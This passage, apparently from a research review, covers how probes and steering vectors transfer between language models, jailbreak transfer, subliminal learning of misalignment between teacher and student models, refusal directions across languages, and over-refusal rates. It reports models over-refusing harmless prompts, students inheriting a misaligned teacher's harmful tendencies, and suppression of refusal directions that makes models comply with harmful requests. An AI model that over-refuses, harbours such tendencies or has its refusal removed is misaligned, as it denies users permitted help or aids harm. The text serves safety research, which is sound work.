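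The last term keeps the entries of $M$ small. Without it, $M$ could fit chance patterns in the sample, since a map between two models of width 4,096 has about 17 million entries. The solution is $M = C_{BA}(C_{AA}+\alpha I)^{-1}$, where $C_{AA}$ describes how A's activations vary together across the texts, and $C_{BA}$ describes how B's vary with A's. The map therefore reflects only the variation in the fitting texts. If hardly any of them are in Greek, it will be unreliable for the features that distinguish Greek from English.

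Researchers fit the reverse map, from B to A, in the same way, but it is generally not the inverse of the forward map. If the widths differ, no exact inverse exists, and an imperfect regression also shrinks its predictions towards the average. For example, if each model had a single dimension with a variance of 1, and the two dimensions had a correlation of 0.8, both slopes would be 0.8, so a round trip would multiply a value by 0.64.

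Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained the two maps together and penalised any difference between a vector and the result of mapping it to the other model and back. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted each map separately. Both teams used ordinary text without concept labels. This matters because a map fitted on labelled true and false statements could learn to match the two models' truth directions even if little else about the models matched.

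### One concept, two directions

The rule for converting a direction depends on what the direction is for. A steering vector $\delta$ moves a representation from $h_A$ to $h_A+\delta$. Mapping both points into model B and subtracting gives

$$\big(M_{A\to B}(h_A+\delta)+b\big)-\big(M_{A\to B}h_A+b\big)=M_{A\to B}\,\delta$$

The offset cancels, so a steering direction goes through the forward map.

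A probe $w$ turns a representation into a score, $w\cdot h_A$. In model B, only $h_B$ is available, so the reverse map has to supply an estimate of $h_A$:

$$w\cdot h_A \approx w\cdot\big(M_{B\to A}h_B+b'\big) = \big(M_{B\to A}^\top w\big)\cdot h_B + w\cdot b'$$

The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which inputs score higher. The transpose of the reverse map therefore carries a probe to the other model.

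Suppose both models have two dimensions and the reverse map is $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The forward map is then $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,2)$. If the direction $(1,1)$ works as both a probe and a steering vector for a concept in model A, it becomes $(0.5,\,2)$ for steering model B and $(2,\,0.5)$ for probing it, and these two directions are about 62 degrees apart.

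Pushing A along $(1,1)$ raises its probe score by 2. Pushing B along $(0.5,\,2)$ raises the converted probe's score by the same amount, $0.5\times2+2\times0.5=2$. If a researcher used the wrong rule and pushed B along $(2,\,0.5)$, the score would rise by 4.25. But this push corresponds to $(4,\,0.25)$ in model A, which is mostly a change in the first coordinate, so the probe score would be high even though the push was in the wrong direction.

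The two rules give the same result if the map is a rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. In practice, the importance of the distinction depends on how much the maps between real models stretch some directions and shrink others.

### Between sizes of one family

Chen and colleagues fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model in three families. To test a map, they ran the lower layers of one model, used the map to convert the result, and ran the upper layers of the other model on it to get a prediction. The table gives the prediction error, where lower is better.

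| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller below, larger above | Larger below, smaller above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance, which seems generous. None of the hybrids beats the smaller model alone. The worst Gemma hybrid's error is 0.92 higher than the 9-billion-parameter model's, so it gives the correct next token a probability about 2.5 times lower on average. The maps preserve a lot of information but lose some that the upper layers need.

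Probes transferred better. On eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and converted for Pythia-160M was about as accurate on average as one trained on Pythia-160M. Converted probes built from a few sparse-autoencoder features did badly on code and on language identification until the researchers retrained them.

The researchers tested steering by trying to make Gemma answer in another language. The steering vector was the difference in means between, for example, German and English text. They gave the model 163 prompts that didn't ask for another language and counted the answers in the target language.

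| Target language | 2B, its own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, its own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

Converted vectors worked well for German and Spanish and failed for Latvian. Success rose with how common a language was in the web text used to fit the map. This pattern is consistent with a fault in the map, which was fitted on few examples of the rarer languages. The 2B model's own Hungarian vector worked 72% of the time, so the model clearly represents Hungarian in a way that can steer its output.

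Surprisingly, the 9B model's own vector produced French only 9% of the time, while the vector converted from the smaller model did so 69% of the time. The same thing happened for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Chen and colleagues summarise transfer as the converted vector's success rate divided by that of the model's own vector, capped at 1, so French counts as perfect transfer. This hides the fact that the standard way of finding a steering vector failed in the larger model. Steering towards particular answer formats transferred less well than steering towards languages, possibly because the fitting text contained none of the special markers that separate turns in a chat.

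Chen and colleagues also converted a whole feature dictionary from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Features for sentence structure, such as one that activates on the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings.

If model A has a width of 768, a map from it to a larger model B can only produce directions in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions, however wide B is. The map would therefore miss concepts that only B has.

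### Between families

Sadeghi and Becker compared three chat models from different developers: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They first asked whether the direction that detects a concept best within one model is also the one that steers it best. They tested directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ records how activations vary among examples of the same class. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference in means. A small one gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class already differ a lot.

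The best probes came from a fairly small $\lambda$, while the best steering vectors came from a larger one, which brought them closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did, when both disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. So even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it.

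The transfer test converted probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models, in both directions. A probe's score was the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, which is 50% by chance. Converted probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Converted steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. For truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma, for example, the probe kept 89% and the steering vector 44%.

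The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the target models' own probes were nearly perfect, and near the top of the scale a probe can get noticeably worse without its score changing much. On a scale that doesn't saturate, converted probes kept 65–79% and beat steering in nine cases rather than 11. Nine of the 12 cases were also inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on ordinary text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

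The evidence that the conversion rule matters is much clearer. Converting probes into Gemma with the steering rule instead of the probe rule reduced their performance from 86–91% of that of Gemma's own probes to between −10% and 17%. Steering vectors converted from Gemma with the probe rule had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, while the correct rule gave 62–81%. The wrong rule did less damage between LLaMA and Qwen, so a researcher who tested only that pair might not have noticed the mistake.

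Two directions can also have similar effects without being similar themselves. The sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred into Gemma had little similarity to Gemma's own (cosines of −0.17 and −0.02), but they had about 70% of its effect. This is probably because Gemma's own difference in means lies mostly along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

### Rotations, size and pictures

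Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation is enough. For each word $t$, they computed

$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score the word at its output, and $J$ records how a small change at an earlier layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. The result is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word.

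One study of 17 language models from five families fitted a rotation from one model's word directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors had 92% of the steering effect of vectors from the best unrestricted linear map. This is more than theory guarantees, because two models with identical predictions could still differ by a map that stretches some directions. But the 92% doesn't show how vectors from either map compare with the target model's own.

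Sadeghi and Becker found something similar for probes. A rotation worked about as well as the proper probe rule in 10 of their 12 cases, and did clearly worse only for sentiment probes carried into Gemma. They did not test steering with a rotation.

Murphy and Brostow also measured how similarly 23 language models, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, arrange their word directions. Similarity between families (debiased CKA) averaged 0.50 at the first layer and 0.78 near the end. The output vectors alone gave 0.64, which means that much of the similarity doesn't depend on the layers in between. Within families, similarity rose with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off, so by this measure language models mostly converge at sizes that are now small.

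Word directions also transferred to image models. The researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only LLaMA model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's representation of a dog photograph. The model then answered that the picture showed an elephant. Because the vision-language model's training on paired images and text could explain the match, they also tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Word directions, mapped by a rotation fitted on about 580 class names, could steer the classifiers towards classes outside that set. Directions from the classifiers could also steer a language model towards the corresponding words.

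This is surprising given the low neighbour overlap between image and language models. But the classifiers had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named, so their training had already organised the images around concepts that language has words for. It's not clear that the same method would work for an image model trained without labels, or for concepts that are hard to photograph.

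### Safety directions and the size gap

Safety researchers would like to carry a truthfulness direction between models. Sadeghi and Becker also tested a direction for "unknown", which they derived from questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. Steering a model in this direction makes it say "I don't know" more often. "Unknown" probes converted from another model kept 89–96% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Converted steering vectors produced only 30–79% of the extra "I don't know" answers that the target's own vector did, on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure. Some loss is expected because the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer.

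In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) used 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests to find a refusal direction in each of nine chat models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They then permanently strengthened that direction in the same model's weights. Refusals of harmful requests rose in all nine models, from 81.3% to 99.5% in the most improved one, Yi-6B. The smallest model also refused more harmless requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues computed each direction in the model that they changed, so their result shows that the same method works in many models, but not that one model's refusal direction would work in another. Chen and colleagues mention two 2025 studies, by Lee and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues, that used linear maps to carry steering vectors between models, including for safety purposes.

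None of these steering tests between language models spans a large difference in size. Chen and colleagues went from about 2 to 9 billion parameters, Sadeghi and Becker went from 8 to 12 billion, and Murphy and Brostow compared models of roughly equal size across families. The most useful application for safety would be finding a direction in a small open model and using it in one a hundred times larger, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether that would work.

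### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail. It might be a picture that a classifier mislabels, or a jailbreak, which is a request worded so that a chat model gives help that its safety training taught it to refuse. Inputs that mislead one model often mislead others without any conversion.

Shared failures don't prove shared representations, since models can behave alike while representing things differently, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

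Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured jailbreak strength and model similarity for 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They ran every model ten times on each of 10,329 jailbreak inputs from an existing benchmark, and an automatic judge scored how harmful and helpful the responses were. For each pair of models, they tested how well an input's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once on the other. They measured similarity by neighbour overlap on 10,000 harmless prompts, so that it wouldn't depend on how the models refuse.

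Pairs with high overlap never had weak transfer, while transfer varied among pairs with low overlap and was sometimes strong. The relationship between overlap and transfer was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship gets stronger with scale.

Angell and colleagues plot 380 pairs of models, but only 190 are distinct, because each pair appears twice with the same averaged transfer score. Only six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more, which gives 15 pairs, and three of those six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The researchers also measured overlap at the depth where it best predicted transfer. The overall pattern is probably real, but the claim about scale needs testing on more large models. Pairs with high overlap may also share a developer, training data and safety training,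 and the correlation alone can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the representations.

If the pattern does hold, convergence would tend to give models the same weaknesses in how they represent requests, and a developer could not count on a second model to catch what the first one missed.

### Why some transfers fail

Changes to a model's internal representations mostly don't carry over to other models the way changes to inputs do. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains this with two networks that compute the same function.

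1. The first network represents an input as $h$ and outputs $w\cdot h$. The second represents it as $Qh$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and outputs $(Qw)\cdot(Qh)$, which is the same number.
2. Any input that misleads the first network also misleads the second, because their outputs are identical.
3. Now add a vector $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $(Qw)\cdot\delta$.
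4. If $\delta$ points along $w$, the second change is $\cos\theta$ times the first, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, $\cos\theta$ is typically about 1/64 in size.

The effect nearly disappears even though the networks are equivalent. Adding $Q\delta$ to the second network would fully restore it, by the same rule that applies to steering vectors.

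The experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* fit this account. Adversarial changes to images transferred between image classifiers, but changes to the classifiers' internal representations did not. Text jailbreaks could transfer between language models, but vector jailbreaks did not. Jailbreaks hidden in pictures also generally failed to transfer between vision-language models, as earlier studies had found. This may be because each model converts pictures into vectors in its own way before its language layers receive them. Failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models represent things differently, since the attack may have failed only because nobody converted it from one model's coordinates to the other's.

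### Subliminal learning

Behaviour can also pass from one model to another through training data unrelated to that behaviour, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their original experiments. A "teacher" model that had been made to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even when any reference to the trait was filtered out. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model.

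There is a simple reason why a shared starting point would help. Let both models start from parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's fine-tuning move it to $\theta_0+\Delta$. For a small $\Delta$, the teacher's outputs on any input $x$ differ from the student's by about $G_x\Delta$, where $G_x$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to $G_x^\top G_x\Delta$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

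$$\Delta\cdot G_x^\top G_x\Delta = \lVert G_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So whatever $x$ is about, the student never moves against the teacher's direction and usually moves some way along it. If the teacher's small step lowered some loss, such as the error on "my favourite animal is the owl", the student's step tends to lower that loss too. A student with different parameters has different derivatives, so the argument no longer applies. Transfer is still possible in that case, but not guaranteed.

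*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector similar to the teacher's. Checking which animal preferences the teacher's vector could induce directly predicted which ones a student would acquire. This fits the conversion problem, since a vector works between copies of one model without a map, but a different model would need one, and lists of numbers don't supply it. The paper also reports attempts to pass three preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in both directions. Five of the six students ended near or below their starting rate. For instance, a Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers chose tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%. The sixth rose only from 11.9% to 13.2%.

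Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the condition is less strict than this suggests. They separated two meanings of "the same starting weights": the same random numbers before pretraining, and the same finished model before fine-tuning. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences and counted how many chose the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than every control student did. The control students' numbers came from a teacher without the preference.

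| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
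| OLMo: training text, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

In each of these rows, at most about 6% of students would beat every control by chance, so transfer happened even between families. It was far weaker than between copies of one pretrained model, though. Sharing only the initial random weights helped transfer in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. The gains in the right-hand column come only from students that beat every control, so the typical gain between different models is smaller than the column shows.

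These results don't really contradict the failed transfer between OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues looked for any effect across many training settings in small models without chat training. A gain of two points in a minority of runs would be easy to miss in a single run. They also cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary prose, which can carry much more meaning than numbers.

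Part of the signal was in how often the teacher chose each number. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. The new sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo, and earlier researchers who made related changes to the data for chat models found that transfer largely disappeared. The steering-vector account also lost some support, because in Pythia the effect of the teacher's vector no longer predicted transfer once the researchers controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

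*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a favourite-animal test can't distinguish a student model that has acquired the teacher's preference for owls from one that has acquired only the concept of owls.

Misalignment is a more serious trait, and it passes between copies of a model under several kinds of training. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to give harmful answers, then used it to train a student on harmless prompts. Both started from the same aligned model. The student became somewhat misaligned when it imitated the teacher's written answers, and more so when it wrote its own answers and the teacher only supplied a probability for each token. Filtering the training text would not have helped in the second case, because the teacher hadn't written any of it. The training data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, while the teacher determined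 the kinds of task where it appeared most. Training with an aligned teacher made misaligned students safe again.

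## Does safety training in one language carry over to others?

Safety training data is mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets contained only English. Developers therefore often train a model to refuse dangerous requests in English and rely on it to refuse the same requests in Tajik, with few or no Tajik examples. If larger models share more features between languages, refusals might carry over better as models grow. But larger models also understand Tajik better, so a higher refusal rate in Tajik isn't enough to show that the English training carried over better.

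### From an English refusal to a Tajik one

Models that share features between languages share them mostly in their middle layers, as in the antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, found the same pattern in 7-billion-parameter models that solve maths problems in ten languages. Neurons active in only one or a few languages are common in the early layers, and neurons active in all ten dominate the middle. Single-language neurons peak again in later layers, before the last layers choose the words. If refusal works the same way, safety training in English strengthens a link in the middle layers between features for harmful requests and features for refusing. A harmful request in Tajik would then activate the same harm features, which would activate the refusal features, and the late layers would write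 the refusal in Tajik.

This route can fail in three ways. The model may not detect the harm, because its early layers connect Tajik words only weakly to the shared features. It may detect the harm but not refuse, if the link that training strengthened depends partly on English. Or it may refuse in the wrong language.

Ignoring refusals that happen for other reasons, the first two steps multiply:

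$$P(\text{refuse}) = P(\text{recognise harm}) \times P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harm recognised})$$

Suppose a small model recognises 60% of harmful Tajik requests and refuses 80% of the ones it recognises, so it refuses 48% overall. A larger model that recognises 90% and refuses the same share of those would refuse 72%. Its refusal rate is 50% higher, but only because it understands Tajik better.

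### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages. For each language, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of request. When they suppressed the English direction, models from several families began to answer harmful requests in every language tested. Suppressing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well. Adding the English direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

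The refusal direction is largely shared across languages, but models don't refuse equally well in all of them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the step before refusal, in which the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured how cleanly the two kinds of request form separate clusters, using a silhouette score that approaches 1 for compact, well-separated clusters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English but 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. Harmful requests that the model complied with lay between the two clusters, as one would expect if the model had not clearly identified them as harmful.

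The scores match the gap in refusals between English and the other languages, but not the differences among those other languages. German had the lowest score of the five languages measured, yet Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 3.5% of harmful German requests. Yoruba had the second-highest score, 0.32, but by far the worst refusal rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba clusters are compact but poorly separated, which the score can't distinguish well from clear separation.

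Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, emphasise the second break, in which the model understands the language but doesn't refuse. They looked for safety pathways, meaning pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers that tend to activate together on harmful requests, or in which changing the first neuron clearly changes the second. They then took the pathways English shares with each of nine other languages and replaced those neurons' activations with their averages on harmless text. On one benchmark, the share of non-English answers that were unsafe rose from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Disrupting the same number of random pathways made almost no difference.

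The shared pathways clearly matter, but the sizes of these effects are hard to interpret. In Qwen3-8B, disrupting the shared pathways did more damage than disrupting all of a language's safety pathways (92% against 83%), even though the full set contains the shared ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether the disrupted neurons are involved in recognizing harm or in refusing. Miao and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a general-knowledge question correctly in a language and then complies with a harmful request in it. The correct answer shows that the model understands the language, but it may still have missed the harm in that request. Asking it in the same language whether the request is harmful would be a more direct test.

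### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in Wang and colleagues' set that clearly lacks training data and language tools. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after suppressing one language's refusal direction.

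| Language of request | No change | English direction | Belarusian direction | Bashkir direction | Tajik direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 43.9 | 71.9 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 88.6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 84.6 | 92.0 |

The English and Belarusian directions had strong effects on most languages, while the Bashkir direction hardly affected English. Ivanova concludes that transfer depends on how well safety training worked in the source language. This is to be expected because, if a model refuses only 8% of harmful Tajik requests, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless Tajik requests will contain little information about refusal.

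The effects on Bashkir and Tajik requests are hard to see in the raw figures because the model already answered most of them. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing each change by the room left for an increase:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

For Tajik requests with the English direction suppressed, this is $(0.991-0.920)/0.080$, or 0.89. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised the share of Belarusian requests answered from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the available room. Her claim that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably work on any language, including their own, is therefore too strong for Tajik. The correction also magnifies small changes when there is little room for an increase. For example, the Bashkir direction scores −1.30 on Bashkir requests because the share answered fell by about 16 percentage points.

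Adding the English refusal direction raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 8% to 57% in Tajik and from 12% to 59% in Bashkir. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, at least sometimes, but without the added direction harmful requests rarely trigger a refusal. This doesn't show that the model recognised the harm, because adding the direction pushes it towards refusal whatever the request is about.

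The model's poor understanding of the requests could explain much of the pattern. Ivanova had to rely on machine translations, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Her main measure counts any reply other than a refusal as compliance, including a confused answer to a badly translated request. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of requests but gave a successful harmful answer to only 16%.

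None of these three studies isolates the effect of model size. Wang and colleagues included models of several sizes but did not control for differences in how they were trained, Miao and colleagues used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and Ivanova used only one model.

### The same refusal training at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Krasnodębska and colleagues trained models of two sizes on the same safety data. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters in which another developer had removed the refusal direction. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. For each harmful question, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was a compliant reply. The data had 2,889 such pairs in each of 12 European languages.

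They tested each model on 1,400 new harmful questions per language. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers. The "major" languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the "smaller" ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Safety training | 8B, major | 8B, smaller | 70B, major | 70B, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
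| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six major languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Safety training in English alone removed most unsafe answers in every language for both the larger and the smaller model, so much of the refusal behaviour carried over. But in the smaller languages, the larger model still gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as the smaller one after this training. In Slovenian, 19.8% of the larger model's answers were unsafe, compared with 2.1% of the smaller model's.

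Krasnodębska and colleagues also measured language consistency, the share of replies in the language of the question. It stayed close to 100% in the 70B model under every kind of training. In the 8B model, English-only training reduced it by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. So although the 8B model gave few unsafe answers to Slovenian questions, it gave many of its answers in another language, presumably English. The 70B model kept replying in Slovenian but complied with about a fifth of the harmful questions.

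Some developers may accept replies in the wrong language. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to no more than 2% of the questions, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever language the question was in. That is safe but not very helpful for a user who can't read English.

The comparison also helps to separate transfer from understanding, because the researchers tested the models on Global MMLU, a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After English-only safety training, the 8B model scored 41% in Lithuanian and 64% in English, while the 70B model scored 61% and 81%. The larger model did much better in Lithuanian, and its gap to English was slightly smaller, yet it gave more unsafe answers in Lithuanian, 8.2% against 3.4%. Better understanding evidently doesn't guarantee better transfer, and it may even increase unsafe answers by making a model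 better able to write a coherent harmful reply in Lithuanian.

This is the best-controlled size comparison here, but it covers only two models from one family. The original Llama models had already received safety training, and removing one direction may have left much of it intact. If so, the English examples may have restored an old multilingual behaviour instead of creating a new one that spread to other languages. The released models, with refusal intact, show the opposite trend in the smaller languages, with 18.5% unsafe answers at 8 billion parameters and 4.4% at 70 billion. Meta may have trained the two differently, so size isn't necessarily the reason.

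The effect of adding languages is also less clear than Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest. They report that training on all twelve languages worked best for both the 8B and 70B models, but in their averages over all languages, it gave the 8B model the highest rate of unsafe answers of the four kinds of training, at 3.5%. Training on all twelve used twelve times as many examples as English-only training, so the 70B model's improvement could come from the extra examples as well as the extra languages.

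### Related languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, and they report better transfer between related languages. A model trained only on Czech gave unsafe answers in Polish 3.9% of the time, compared with 33% for one trained only on Latvian. The unsafe rate was 1.9% in Portuguese after training on Spanish, and 2.1% in Spanish after training on Portuguese.

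But English and French were better sources than the related languages. After training in English, 2.0% of answers in Polish and 0.4% in Portuguese were unsafe. After training in French, the figures were 2.3% and 0.8%. Relatedness didn't reliably help Lithuanian and Latvian either. After training in Latvian, 18.0% of answers in Lithuanian were unsafe, one of the worst results for that language. The model's existing ability in the source language seems to matter at least as much as whether the two languages are related. These runs used only the 8B model, so they don't show whether relatedness matters less in larger models.

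### Refusing too much

A model could avoid all unsafe answers by refusing everything. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) therefore paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that have nearly the same wording. They replaced the phrases that made a prompt harmful with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. Over-refusal is the share of harmless versions that a model refuses.

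The table covers released models tested in 60 languages. It gives the percentage of translated harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer and the percentage of harmless ones the model refused.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 |

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't remove the trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones. The two Apertus models are the closest to a fair comparison because they come from the same open family. The larger one refused fewer harmless prompts but answered more harmful ones, which is mostly a shift along the same trade-off. Qwen3.5-27B did better than Llama-3.3-70B on both measures with fewer than half as many parameters. Still, these comparisons are between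 finished products and don't hold the training data fixed. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, since safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

The researchers trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on data in 44 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on example answers cut unsafe answers from 15.9% to 1.7% but raised over-refusal from 4.5% to 14.1%. Preference training then brought over-refusal down to 5.3%, with unsafe answers at 2.0%. Languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it. This is good evidence that safety training in dozens of languages transfers to others, but it doesn't show transfer from English alone.

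They also made localised versions of the harmful prompts, which refer to local groups, events or institutions. Translated and localised prompts often exposed different failures. Of the failures that appeared with only one of the two kinds of prompt, about 45% appeared only with the localised prompts. A model can't recognise a request as support for an extremist group if it has never learned about the group, and more English refusal training wouldn't fix that.

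### Toxicity and truthfulness

English safety training also seems to reduce toxic output in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested their models on two multilingual toxicity benchmarks. Every kind of training, including English-only, cut harmful responses from roughly 20% to below 5% in each language. The refusal training was the same for both model sizes, but the rates after training were so low that an effect of size would be hard to see. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues that trained models in English to reduce social bias and toxicity. Preference training significantly lowered bias in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones.

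Refusal training doesn't always reduce toxicity. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments, the toxicity score of an Apertus model without earlier safety training fell from 45.9 to 7.1 after refusal training. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, which had already had safety training, rose slightly from 4.4 to 6.1.

The evidence on truthfulness comes from training models to translate. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, translated a benchmark of common misconceptions into eight languages. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to translate fact-rich English text into a few selected languages. Averaged over nine languages, a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness rose from 31.5 to 37.4 for LLaMA-3-8B, from 28.5 to 31.0 for Mistral-7B and from 22.2 to 31.9 for Gemma-7B. Gains on multiple-choice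 questions were at most 1.4 points.

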